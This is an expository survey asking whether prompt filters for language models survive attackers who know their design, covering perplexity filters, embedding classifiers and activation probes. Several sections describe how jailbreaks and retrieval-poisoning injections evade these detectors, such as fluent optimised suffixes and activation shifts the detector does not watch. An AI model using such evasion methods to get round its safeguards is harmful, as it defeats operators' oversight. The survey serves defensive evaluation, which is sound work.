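# Do prompt filters for language models still work when attackers know their design?

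## Kerckhoffs's principle and how prompt filters work

An input filter examines a prompt, or a document passed to a language model, and can block or flag it before the model acts on it. Companies that run chatbots use these filters to keep users from getting, for example, help with making weapons. Companies that run AI agents, which read web pages and emails and act on a user's behalf, use them to catch hostile instructions in what the agent reads. Many filters are themselves machine-learning models, trained on examples of attacks and ordinary text.

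Developers commonly test a filter on a collection of known attacks. These tests leave out attackers who study the filter and then write new attacks against it. Cryptographers had the same problem with ciphers in the nineteenth century. Their rule, now standard in computer security, was to judge a defence on the assumption that the attacker knows how it works.

### The enemy knows the system

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher. He wrote that a few people exchanging letters for a short time can rely on ingenious tricks, but commanders who must correspond for years cannot, because they can't agree on new conventions whenever they like and the enemy may capture whatever they carry. His famous second requirement is that the system must not demand secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without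 causing trouble. The key is the small piece of information that does have to stay secret, and the third requirement is that correspondents must be able to remember it without notes and change it at will. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, their preface to an English edition, remark that the second requirement gets all the publicity while people often forget the clause about replacing the key.

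Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean secrecy of the material part of the system, such as its tables, codebooks and machines. He objected on practical grounds that if many officers hold a secret apparatus, any engagement involving one of them can expose it, even if nobody turns traitor. He recalled that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the French general Suchet's cipher and used it to help his countrymen retake two towns. Kerckhoffs wanted the army to replace its codebook with a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

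The American mathematician Claude Shannon made the rule part of his theory in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) by assuming that the enemy "knows the system being used". He conceded that a real codebreaker often does not. But he argued that the assumption is safe because it is pessimistic, and realistic in the long run because a designer must expect the enemy to discover the system eventually.

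Shannon defined a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations *T*₁, *T*₂, … *T*ₘ, each with some probability of being the one in use. Encrypting with key *i* turns the message *M* into the cryptogram *E* = *T*ᵢ*M*. The enemy knows the whole family and all the probabilities, but not *i*. When the design is public, the message is therefore protected only by the enemy's uncertainty about which key the sender chose. A system with a single key "has no secrecy", Shannon wrote, because the enemy can apply the one inverse transformation and read the message.

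A large number of keys is not enough to make a cipher secure. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, yet Shannon calculated that some 30 letters of intercepted English usually leave only one possible solution, and Kerckhoffs showed how to find such solutions by counting letters. A good modern cipher has no such shortcut, so an attacker has to try keys one by one. With a 128-bit key, a machine testing a trillion keys a second would need around ten billion billion years to try them all. The key takes up 16 bytes. A computer picks it at random, so knowing the design does not help an attacker guess it, and if someone steals it, the owner can generate another in a fraction of a second. A cipher can meet Kerckhoffs's requirement because its only secret is this short, random and easy to replace. The encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* still lists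 the rule among the main design principles of modern cryptosystems.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on AI that cryptographers can often prove an algorithm is secure under stated conditions, but no such proofs yet exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms. People adopt defences for AI systems because they appear to work, and a new kind of attack can defeat them.

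### What a filter does

Filters differ a great deal in what they measure, but nearly all of them go through the same steps.

1. A text *x* arrives. It may be a user's message, a whole conversation, or a web page or file that an agent has fetched.
2. The filter computes features of the text, that is, numbers that describe it. There may be just one, such as how surprising the wording is to a language model, or there may be thousands, taken from the inner layers of a neural network.
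3. A scoring function combines the features into a single score *s*(*x*), where a higher score means that the text looks more like an attack.
4. The filter compares the score with a threshold *τ*, which the operator has chosen in advance.
5. If *s*(*x*) is at or above *τ*, the filter blocks the text and the user receives a stock refusal. Otherwise the text goes on to the model unchanged.

Some operators use a second language model as the filter and ask it whether the text is an attack. Its answer replaces the score and the threshold.

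*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of safeguards against misuse, sorts them by whether they act before the model, inside it while it computes, or after it. An output filter belongs to the last group and checks the model's answer before the user sees it. A prompt that gets past an input filter may still fail, because the developer has also trained the model to refuse certain requests. *SoK* therefore counts an attack as successful only if the safeguard allows it and the model produces the harmful answer. A prompt garbled enough to get past the filter fails if the model can't understand it. So the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the forbidden result, depends on both the model and the filter.

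A jailbreak is a prompt with which a user gets a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in data that a model reads, meant to make the model act against its user. (NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection, and uses "direct prompt injection" for a user's attempt to override the instructions of an application's designer.) Someone attempting a jailbreak can read the model's reply and try again at once, whereas someone who plants an injection in a web page controls only the page and may never learn whether it worked, unless they can run the same agent themselves.

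### Two kinds of error

A filter's true positive rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a prompt catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless prompts.

The false positive rate an operator can tolerate depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a service receives one million harmless prompts and 100 attacks a day, and its filter catches 90 of the attacks. With a 1% false positive rate, the filter also blocks 10,000 harmless prompts, so fewer than 1% of the prompts it flags are attacks. Lowering the rate to 0.05% reduces the number of harmless prompts blocked to 500, but only about 15% of flagged prompts are attacks. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this problem because a filter that let every prompt through would be 99.99% accurate.

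Operators of large services therefore need very low false positive rates, and they get them by setting the threshold high. This helps attackers, because a filter that lets through more odd but harmless text also leaves more room for attacks that resemble it.

### What the attacker knows

An adaptive attacker designs or tunes the attack against the specific defence in use. How well that works depends on what information the attacker has.

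| The attacker | What the attacker has | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| is unaware of the defence | The unprotected model, or one like it | Attacks that work on the model and get past the filter only by luck |
| knows the design | The type of filter, perhaps also its training method | Building a similar filter and practising on it |
| can query the filter (black-box access) | The filter's response to any text the attacker sends | Trial and error against the real thing |
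| holds the weights (white-box access) | Every number that determines the filter's output | Computing the score of any text in private, and working out which changes would lower it |

The rows are not strictly cumulative. Any customer of a public chatbot can query its filter to some extent without knowing what kind of filter it is, and a reader of a technical paper may know the design of a filter they cannot query. Some query access also reveals more than others. An attacker who sees the filter's score after each attempt can tell whether the last change helped, while one who sees only whether the prompt was blocked learns much less.

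Researchers know these distinctions well but still mostly test against the attacker in the first row. A recent example is *AlcaTRAz*, a defence from the Brno University of Technology and the software company Red Hat. It rewrites prompts instead of blocking them, inserting punctuation at chosen positions to break up the wording that many jailbreaks depend on. An evolutionary search program finds the rule for what to insert and where. Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026) tested the defence on 33 models and 22 types of jailbreak and had another model grade the answers from 0 (no help to the attacker) to 10 (full compliance). The share of answers graded 8 or higher fell from 49.8% to 26.9%, and answers to ordinary questions were hardly any worse. Llama Guard, a filter from Meta, cut that share to 6.0% in the same tests, but the average grade for answers to ordinary questions fell from 8.62 to 1.10,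 which is consistent with a very high false positive rate. Reš and colleagues warn that this drop may be partly due to how they set up Llama Guard.

All these figures describe attackers who did not know that the defence existed. Reš and colleagues distinguish two stronger kinds of attacker, one who knows that some such defence is active and one who knows the rule itself. They tested neither, and they claim no robustness against the second. They add that this omission is common in work on prompt-level defences, which researchers typically test on fixed sets of attacks. The omission could well matter here, because the jailbreak that best withstood *AlcaTRAz* relies on automated search to find its wording, and an attacker could rerun that search with the defence switched on. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and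 got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

### The precedent from image recognition

The same thing had happened earlier with images. An adversarial example is an input, typically a picture, altered so slightly that a person doesn't notice the change but a neural network misclassifies it. By 2017 researchers had failed to build networks that classified such pictures correctly, so several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. Their detectors served the same purpose as a language model's input filter.

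In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten of these detectors from seven papers. Some were second neural networks trained to recognise altered pictures. Others ran statistical tests on the pixels or on the network's internal values, blurred the picture first, or added randomness to the network to see whether its answer varied. Code for seven of the ten was unavailable, even on request, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt those detectors themselves.

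Carlini and Wagner first tested the ten detectors against an attacker who did not know a detector was in use. Six did much worse than their inventors had believed, because the general attack was stronger than the ones the inventors had used. They then gave the attacker full knowledge of each detector, including its weights, and all ten failed. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple pictures. Where it was informative, they also tested an attacker who knew the type of detector and how it had been trained but did not have its weights. This attacker trained a substitute on separate data, attacked the substitute, and used the resulting pictures against the original.

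One of the detectors shows how much an attacker could gain from knowing about it. Kathrin Grosse and colleagues had retrained a network that classifies handwritten digits, adding an eleventh category for altered pictures. It caught 98.5% of the pictures made by an attacker unaware of it. Carlini and Wagner then aimed the same attack at the retrained network and succeeded every time, with alterations only about 10% larger than those needed against the unprotected network.

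An attacker who is unaware of the detector looks for an input that meets one condition, namely that it fools the model. An attacker who knows about the detector looks for an input that meets two:

the model gives the result the attacker wants, **and** *s*(*x*) < *τ*.

Wang and colleagues define a successful jailbreak by the same two conditions. Carlini and Wagner combined the conditions into a single quantity that is small only when both hold, and had a computer lower it step by step. The detector's training gives little protection against such a search. The detector was trained on attacks that were not designed to avoid it, and the traits it learned to recognise were by-products of how those attacks were made. That training did not remove the inputs that fool the model and look normal to the detector. Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known property distinguishes adversarial examples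 in general from ordinary pictures.

The detector that held up best used randomness. It ran the network 30 times on each picture, switching off a different random part each time, and flagged the picture if the answers varied too much. Against an unaware attacker, it caught 75% of altered digits and 95% of altered colour photographs. Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to evade it failed, with the detector still catching 60%. They traced the failure to how they had set up their search, changed the setup, and succeeded 98% of the time. If the detector's inventors had tried only the first version, they could have reported in good faith that it withstood an informed attacker. The randomness still made the attack harder. Attackers couldn't predict which parts of the network would be off, so an alteration had to work for nearly any choice. It had to be almost twice as large for the digits, where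 people began to be able to see it, and about five times as large for the photographs, where they still could not. Carlini and Wagner called this the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken.

They asked designers of future detectors to show that attackers who know how a detector works fail to evade it, and to report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. They made the second request because, on colour photographs, detectors of the kind that Grosse and colleagues had built caught 70% of attacks only at a false positive rate of 40%. On the service with a million harmless prompts a day, that rate would mean wrongly blocking 400,000 of them.

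Text is harder to attack with than images in one respect and easier in another. It can only change by whole characters or words, never by imperceptible amounts, which makes automatic search harder. Nasr and colleagues still found the methods borrowed from image attacks unreliable on language models. But image attackers had to stay close to a given picture, while someone writing a jailbreak can use any wording that gets the result.

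### The missing key

Kerckhoffs's test for a filter would be to publish everything about it except the key and see whether it still stops attacks. An ordinary classifier has no obvious key. Once trained, it computes one fixed function, and anyone with a copy can privately test which texts it lets through. It resembles Shannon's system with a single key, except that the filter would need to hide the set of harmful texts it misses rather than a message.

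The weights are the obvious choice of key, since a company can keep them on its own servers, but they make a poor one. They may run to billions of numbers, and they are far from random, because the training data and method largely determine how the classifier behaves. An attacker who knows both can train a substitute that makes many of the same mistakes. When Carlini and Wagner did this to the randomised detector on handwritten digits, 90% of the pictures they had made with the substitute also fooled the original. Replacing the weights means retraining the classifier, which may well leave the same weaknesses if the data is similar. The threshold is short and easy to change, but an attacker can aim for a score well below it, and the operator cannot lower it far without blocking more harmless prompts.

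The rule inside *AlcaTRAz* looks more like a key because it is small and separate from the rest of the design. But replacing a stolen cipher key takes almost no work, while finding this rule took a search over 105 generations of 50 candidate rules. Each candidate was tried on 230 prompts, so the search required about 1.2 million calls to a language model and as many to the model that graded the answers. Keeping a filter's design or weights secret may still make attacks slower and more expensive, but this protection is weaker than the kind Kerckhoffs asked for, and it lasts only until someone discovers the design or weights or learns enough about them by sending queries.

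## Perplexity filters and other tests of text statistics

The simplest prompt filters measure how a prompt is written, regardless of what the user is requesting. The best known compute perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. A defender can keep even less of such a filter secret than of a trained classifier, because the language model is often public and the only other component is a threshold.

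### How perplexity works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The perplexity of a text of *N* tokens is

PPL = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(tokenᵢ)),

where *p*(tokenᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. Fluent text scores low because each word is fairly predictable from the words before it.

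Interest in perplexity filters began with GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), an automated jailbreak that Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It adds a suffix to a forbidden request and keeps changing the suffix's tokens to make the model less likely to refuse. The search doesn't reward readable text, and nonsense strings vastly outnumber sentences, so the suffixes come out as gibberish. A language model assigns a low probability to nearly every token in them.

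Suppose a filter blocks any text with a perplexity of 100 or more. Suppose also that each token has a probability of 0.1 in an ordinary request, 0.0001 in gibberish, and 0.05 in a fluent attack.

| Prompt | Perplexity of the whole prompt | Highest perplexity of any ten tokens in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ordinary tokens | 10 | 10 |
| 20 ordinary tokens and 20 of gibberish | 316 | 10,000 |
| 20 ordinary tokens and 20 of a fluent attack | 14 | 20 |
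| 180 ordinary tokens and 20 of gibberish | 20 | 10,000 |

The filter blocks the short prompt with gibberish and passes the fluent attack by a wide margin. It also passes the long prompt in the last row, which contains the same gibberish, because 180 ordinary tokens lower the average. To prevent this, designers introduced windowed filters, which score short stretches of the prompt separately and use the highest score, so the length of the surrounding text no longer matters.

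Short windows also increase the effect of harmless but unusual text. If perplexity is otherwise 10, a rare surname that takes up four tokens, each with probability 0.0001, raises it to about 158 in a ten-token window but only to 11.5 in a 200-token prompt.

### The filters of 2023

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested both versions against GCG on five small open models. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain English. The filter therefore passed all of these requests when they had no suffix, leaving the model to refuse them. Without a filter, the suffixes succeeded 79% of the time on one model and 96% on another. With either filter, at most 1% of the prompts with suffixes got through on any model.

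Jain and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew about the filter and had white-box access to it. This attacker searched for suffixes that both worked and had low perplexity, much as Carlini and Wagner's attacks on image detectors had to meet two conditions at once. The new suffixes almost always passed the whole-prompt filter. The windowed filter blocked more of them, passing 17% of 20-token suffixes and 32% of ten-token ones. Without a filter, the ten-token suffixes got the forbidden answer 52% of the time, but given the 32% pass rate, at most about a third of attempts could have both passed the windowed filter and got the answer. When the search put more weight on fluency, the suffixes stopped working.

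They concluded that the filter succeeded even against an informed attacker, "with currently available optimizers". That qualification turned out to be important, because the experiment showed only that one search program from 2023 was bad at writing fluent jailbreaks. A better program, or a person, might still be able to write them. Carlini and Wagner's failed first attempt on the randomised image detector had been misleading in the same way.

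The filters flagged too many harmless prompts, whatever the attacker knew. On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% of prompts on average and the windowed filter 8.9%. At the windowed filter's rate, a service receiving a million harmless prompts a day would wrongly block about 89,000. Jain and colleagues called blocking so many harmless prompts untenable and suggested sending flagged prompts to other defences, or using the flags to help identify malicious users.

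In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) looked for a way to reduce these errors. They used GPT-2, a small public model from OpenAI, to measure the perplexity of 1,407 GCG prompts, 79 human-written jailbreaks and about 175,000 harmless prompts. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. But some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, especially short ones containing code, mathematics, misspellings, unusual symbols or languages other than English.

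A single typing error can make a perplexity filter block a harmless prompt. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives the example "This film is good", which has a GPT-2 perplexity of 137. Doubling the last letter raises the perplexity to 1,045. The best single threshold that Alon and Kamfonas found was 997, so a filter using it would block the misspelt sentence.

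To avoid flagging harmless prompts with very high perplexity, Alon and Kamfonas added prompt length as a second feature. Such prompts tend to be short, while a GCG prompt consists of a request followed by a long suffix. A classifier given both numbers can learn that a perplexity of 1,000 is normal in a prompt of five tokens but suspicious in one of fifty. The F2 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct and gives more weight to the first, rose from 87.2% with a threshold on perplexity alone to 94.2%.

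On the test data, the classifier caught 355 of 359 working GCG prompts but none of the 23 jailbreaks written by people. Alon and Kamfonas did not test it against an attacker who knew its design, but they acknowledged that perplexity would be useless against machine-made attacks as fluent as human writing.

### Why knowing the filter defeats it

Fluency has little to do with whether a prompt is harmful. GCG's suffixes were gibberish because of how the program searched for them, and an attacker using another method can produce a fluent prompt that still works. Keeping the threshold or the scoring model secret does little to prevent this, because language models generally assign low perplexity to ordinary English, which the operator has to let through.

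Many attackers can evade a perplexity filter without knowing it exists, because handwritten jailbreaks typically use role-play, invented personas or hypothetical stories, all in normal sentences. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) ran 100 jailbreaks, mostly from public sources such as Reddit and GitHub, on six open models. They applied a windowed perplexity filter at five thresholds, which gave 3,000 results. The filter flagged none of the prompts, although about 11.5% of the results were successful jailbreaks. None of the prompts had been tuned against the filter, so these figures describe the weakest kind of attacker.

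Automated attacks soon became fluent as well. AdvPrompter, BEAST and two different attacks named AutoDAN all produce more readable text. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes low perplexity as "a de facto constraint that attacks must satisfy", because perplexity filters had become established.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, measured how well perplexity detects these attacks and GCG. For each of six models, they compared 1,012 attacks with 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to match the perplexities of three of the fluent attacks. They reported the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, which is 0.5 for guessing. Whole-prompt perplexity scored between 0.46 and 0.51. The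 matching makes this result unsurprising, but it shows that the filter does about as well as guessing when attacks and ordinary traffic are equally fluent overall. The best windowed filter for each model still reached 0.77 to 0.91, because many of these attacks contain short stretches of odd text.

Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *LatentBreak*, also found that windows catch attacks that look fluent on average. They slid a ten-token window along each prompt and set the threshold so that the filter flagged only 0.5% of harmless prompts. It detected most prompts from existing attacks, including the version of AutoDAN that evolves long handwritten templates. They then built an attack to evade perplexity filters, and the filter flagged its prompts about as rarely as it flagged the same harmful requests with no attack added. The attacker needed the target model's weights but did not need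 to query the filter.

In two papers from 2026, perplexity filters did not reduce the success of attacks. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* reports success rates of 98%, 96% and 98% on three models, both with and without the filter. In *Diagnose Before You Refine*, the filter did not reduce the success of any of the automated attacks tested, each of which was limited to ten queries. A filter that checked the model's answers instead cut their success rates to between 1% and 4%, though the attackers had not adapted to that filter.

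Together these results overturn the hopeful conclusion Jain and colleagues reached in 2023, that fluency and effectiveness are hard to combine in an attack prompt. This was true of GCG, but later programs combined them, and people had already been writing such prompts by hand.

### Newer statistical filters

Alshaalan and Rodrigues proposed a filter that looks for a lasting change within a prompt. At each token it measures the model's entropy, which is how uncertain the model is about what comes next. It compares this value with what is typical for the system prompt, the operator's fixed instructions at the start of every conversation. If *Z*ₜ is the standardised difference at token *t*, the filter keeps a running total

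*W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + *Z*ₜ)

and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. In ordinary text the ups and downs should mostly cancel out and the total keeps returning to zero. An optimised suffix tends to keep the entropy slightly raised for many tokens, so the total climbs even if no single window stands out.

The comparison used F1 score, which weights missed attacks and false alarms equally. The new filter scored between 0.77 and 0.85 on the six models, against 0.74 to 0.83 for the best windowed perplexity filters. The improvement came from the running total, and the choice of entropy contributed little. On the one model where both were tested, a running total of ordinary token surprise scored 0.87, against 0.82 for the new filter.

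These scores are too low for a filter that blocks prompts on its own. On the same model, about a fifth of the new filter's alarms were false in a test where half of all prompts were attacks. On a real service, where attacks are rare, nearly all of its alarms would be false. Alshaalan and Rodrigues did not test an attacker who knew about the filter, and they warn that such an attacker might design suffixes that keep the entropy steady. All their attacks also added a suffix to a request, so the results are little evidence of how well the filter detects jailbreaks written as a single continuous story.

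Some jailbreaks disguise a request with a cipher or encoding that the model can decode but its safeguards cannot. In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) detect such prompts by their low average number of characters per token. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, has single tokens for common words but builds unfamiliar strings from short fragments. In one of their examples, a 613-character passage takes 128 tokens in English and 294 after a simple letter-substitution cipher, so the average falls from 4.8 characters per token to 2.1. The best thresholds for the four tokenizers they tested were between 2.7 and 2.9.

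Zychlinski and Kainan applied five encodings to about 20,000 English prompts. The filter distinguished encoded text from plain text with more than 99% accuracy, even in prompts only a few tokens long. A sliding-window version can find an encoded passage inside ordinary text. Perplexity did not clearly separate encoded text from plain text on the same kind of data.

The filter had trouble with Chinese and Arabic, whose scripts also produce few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan dealt with this by adding a second tokenizer that recognises non-Latin scripts. They did not test the filter on encoded text in those scripts or against attackers who knew its design. An obvious way for such attackers to get past the filter is to write in plain language, but this exposes the request to any other filter that checks meaning. Programmers may have good reasons to paste encoded data into a prompt,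 and the test prompts probably include few such cases.

Researchers have also applied perplexity filters to documents that an AI system retrieves to answer a question. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studied prompt injections containing a short machine-optimised string that makes a search system rank the poisoned document near the top. The attacker could query the system's embedding model, which converts texts into numbers for comparison, but did not have its weights. Producing a string for one expected question cost as little as $0.21, and the system retrieved the poisoned text nearly every time across 11 document collections.

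Chang and colleagues tested perplexity filtering against attackers who did and did not know about the filter. When the attacker was unaware of it, the poisoned texts had visibly higher perplexity than clean ones. Once the attacker adapted to the filter, the poisoned texts had lower perplexity than the clean ones, and the attack still worked. Any threshold low enough to block the attacks would then also have blocked clean documents. The attacker needed to know only that the defence measured perplexity, and the adaptation was simple.

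### What these filters are still good for

Statistical filters take little compute and still remove attacks that don't look like natural language. Google's report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that a perplexity threshold worked extremely well on emails containing unreadable machine-made injections and poorly on readable ones. Such a filter forces attackers to give up the off-the-shelf programs that produce gibberish. That was a significant obstacle in 2023, but it is a smaller one now that programs for writing fluent attacks are public.

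The filters also add little computation. Counting characters per token adds almost none because the model has to tokenize the prompt anyway, and the entropy filter reuses probabilities that the model computes as it processes the prompt. Alshaalan and Rodrigues therefore tried their filter as a first stage to select which prompts to send to Llama Guard, a larger and slower filter. On a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of them attacks, it cut calls to Llama Guard by up to 42% with no loss in F1 score.

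This arrangement saves money, but it lets an informed attacker avoid the second stage by writing a prompt that passes the first. It is safer to use the first stage only to flag suspicious prompts, not to clear the rest. An operator can block flagged prompts or examine them more closely, and still send all the others to a filter that judges content, such as a text classifier or a detector that reads a model's activations (the numbers the model computes while processing the prompt).

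## Classifiers on embeddings and internal activations

Perplexity filters fail because a harmful request can be as fluent as a harmless one. Other filters use embeddings or activations, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from the text. These filters are meant to measure what a prompt means, or how the model is about to respond to it, by finding patterns in the numbers that separate attacks from ordinary prompts.

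### From text to numbers

An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that represents a whole text. Developers train embedding models to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks* (Ayub and Majumdar, 2024) compares three embedding models, which produce 384, 1,024 and 1,536 numbers per text.

Activations can come from the same language model that will answer the prompt. The model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer computes a new list of numbers for every token. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, has 36 layers with 2,560 numbers each, or about 92,000 per token. Detectors often read only the last token of the prompt, because by then the model has processed the whole prompt and is about to start its answer.

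A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. Probes add little computation because the model computes its activations anyway. Google uses them in Gemini, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes often stop working when real traffic differs from the training data, for instance when prompts are very long.

### How detectors use the numbers

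A list of *d* numbers is a point in a space with *d* dimensions, so a detector can flag a prompt as suspicious by measuring how close it lies to known attacks in that space. This works almost perfectly on simple handwritten jailbreaks that many people copy, but gives less protection against an attacker who writes something new.

A trained classifier may generalise better. Ayub and Majumdar trained several on the embeddings of 467,057 prompts, about 24% of them malicious. A two-dimensional plot of the embeddings showed no clear boundary between malicious and harmless prompts. Their best classifier had an AUROC of 0.764 and a reported precision and recall of about 0.87. Those figures are consistent if precision and recall are averages over both classes, which would mean the classifier caught only about 56% of the malicious prompts. They did not test the classifiers against an adaptive attacker.

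Other detectors use the model's internal state. *HSF* (Hidden State Filter; Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) plotted the last-layer activations of 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless rewrites of them. In models with safety training, the two sets formed separate clusters, and jailbreaks fell nearer to the harmful one. The clusters disappeared in a model without safety training. The filter is a small neural network trained to find the boundary between the clusters from the activations of the prompt's last few tokens.

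HiddenDetect looks for signs that the model is inclined to refuse. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, listed 20 words and word fragments linked to refusals, such as "sorry" and "illegal". At each layer *l*, the detector converts the activations into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary, *h*ₗ, and compares these scores with a vector *r* that marks the listed words:

*F*ₗ = cos(*h*ₗ, *r*).

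The cosine is high when the two vectors point in similar directions. HiddenDetect adds up the cosines over the layers that best separated six harmful examples from six harmless ones. Jiang and colleagues built it for models that accept pictures as well as text, and its average AUROC on three of them was between 0.83 and 0.92. They acknowledged that some adversarial inputs might evade it but did not test any designed to do so.

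SaP (Safety Polytope), introduced in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025), instead learns a region of safe values. It converts the activations at one layer into a vector *z* and treats the prompt as safe only if *z* satisfies every one of *K* learned limits:

*φ*ₖ · *z* ≤ *ξ*ₖ for *k* = 1, …, *K*.

Each limit is a flat wall, and together the walls enclose the safe region.

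*GradSafe* detects jailbreaks using gradients, which show how each of a model's weights would have to change to make a given answer more likely. Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024) paired prompts with a compliant reply and found that jailbreaks produce similar gradients on certain weights, and that these differ from the gradients harmless prompts produce. Their detector outperformed Llama Guard without further training of the model it used.

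### Testing against full knowledge

In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested these last four detectors against an attacker with white-box access to both the model and the detector. They set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts. False positive rates on the harmless half of the test set were between 3% and 9%.

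The attack extended GCG, the automated search that produces gibberish suffixes. As Carlini and Wagner had done with images, Zhang and colleagues optimized the search for two goals at once, here a compliant answer and a low detector score. They adapted the attack separately to each detector and reported the version that most often jailbroke the model.

They measured the result with what they call the evasion attack success rate:

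attack success rate × (1 − true positive rate).

Against HiddenDetect on Llama2-7B, 81% of the attacks jailbroke the model and the detector caught 4%, so the joint measure is 0.81 × 0.96 = 0.78. The table gives the results for both models.

| Detector | Llama2-7B: attack success | Llama2-7B: true positive rate | Llama2-7B: joint measure | Vicuna-7B: attack success | Vicuna-7B: true positive rate | Vicuna-7B: joint measure |
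|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 81% | 4% | 0.78 | 90% | 0% | 0.90 |
| SaP | 62% | 0% | 0.62 | 92% | 0% | 0.92 |
| HSF | 67% | 28% | 0.48 | 90% | 0% | 0.90 |
| GradSafe | 57% | 12% | 0.50 | 81% | 0% | 0.81 |
| Average | | | 0.60 | | | 0.88 |

HiddenDetect caught 83% of ordinary GCG attacks, SaP 73% and GradSafe 71%, at about the same false positive rate. HSF caught only 38%, so its detection rate had less room to fall when attackers adapted. On Vicuna, the detectors caught essentially none of the adapted attacks, and only the model's own refusals stopped any of them.

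Multiplying the two rates gives the true joint rate only if evading the detector and jailbreaking the model are independent, or if the true positive rate counts only prompts that jailbroke the model. For most of the table, these conditions make little difference. For example, HiddenDetect caught so few attacks on Llama2 that the true joint rate must be between 0.77 and 0.81 even if neither condition holds.

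### The space a detector doesn't watch

If a detector's score depends on only one direction in activation space, moving the activations perpendicular to it leaves the score unchanged. Llama2-7B represents each token with 4,096 numbers at each layer, so 4,095 independent directions remain free. Using several limits, as SaP does, reduces this freedom, but even a few dozen limits leave most directions free.

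This does not by itself show that evasion is possible. An attacker chooses words and can't set the activations directly. A prompt with harmless-looking activations might also get a harmless answer, and it always would if the model could produce a forbidden answer only through the activations that the detector monitors. The results on Llama2 and Vicuna show that a prompt can evade these detectors and still jailbreak the model.

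Zhang and colleagues attribute HiddenDetect's failure to its use of a single layer, but in their own setup it used layers 16 to 29. A more likely weakness is that it relies on a single direction, the one associated with refusal words.

A detector might work better if it used activations from the layer where they control the model's behaviour. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, looked for that layer in Qwen3-4B, using prompts that told a customer-service chatbot to abandon its role. When the chatbot was about to obey, they replaced its activations at one layer with the average from cases in which it had resisted. This had little effect in the first half of the network, but at layer 24 it made the chatbot resist about 90% of the time.

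A probe at layer 24 also detected the attacks best, with an AUROC of 0.993 against 0.888 at layer 1. It caught every attack whose letters had been swapped for similar-looking digits, while the probe at layer 1 caught 13%. But a white-box attack by Wen and colleagues cut the layer-24 probe's true positive rate from 100% to 48% at a false positive rate of 5%, and the chatbot still obeyed. The probe kept more of its ability to detect attacks than most of the detectors in the table, though the models and attacks differ too much for a direct comparison. Wen and colleagues recommend the probe as an additional signal, not as a defence on its own.

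### False alarms on harmless prompts

Some harmless prompts contain alarming words. A shop owner may ask which shoplifting methods to look out for, or a baker may ask how to make a cake shaped like a bomb. Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on such prompts from OR-Bench, a collection designed to reveal unnecessary refusals. They kept the thresholds set on ordinary harmless prompts.

HSF's false positive rate rose from 5% to 32%, and GradSafe's from 4% to 9%. HiddenDetect's rose only from 5% to 6%, and SaP's fell from 4% to 3%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these detectors both miss adapted attacks and wrongly flag harmless prompts that contain alarming words. Their figures support the second claim clearly for HSF, partly for GradSafe and hardly at all for HiddenDetect and SaP. The test may understate false positives, because they left out harmless prompts that the model itself refused.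 They argue that no detector based on the model's internal state could recognise those prompts as harmless.

Moving the threshold can't correct both errors. Suppose the shop owner's question scores 0.7 and an adapted jailbreak scores 0.2. A threshold of 0.2 or lower catches the jailbreak but also blocks the shop owner's question, while any threshold above 0.7 lets both through. A threshold is useful only if attacks generally score higher than harmless prompts, and here the attack scores lower.

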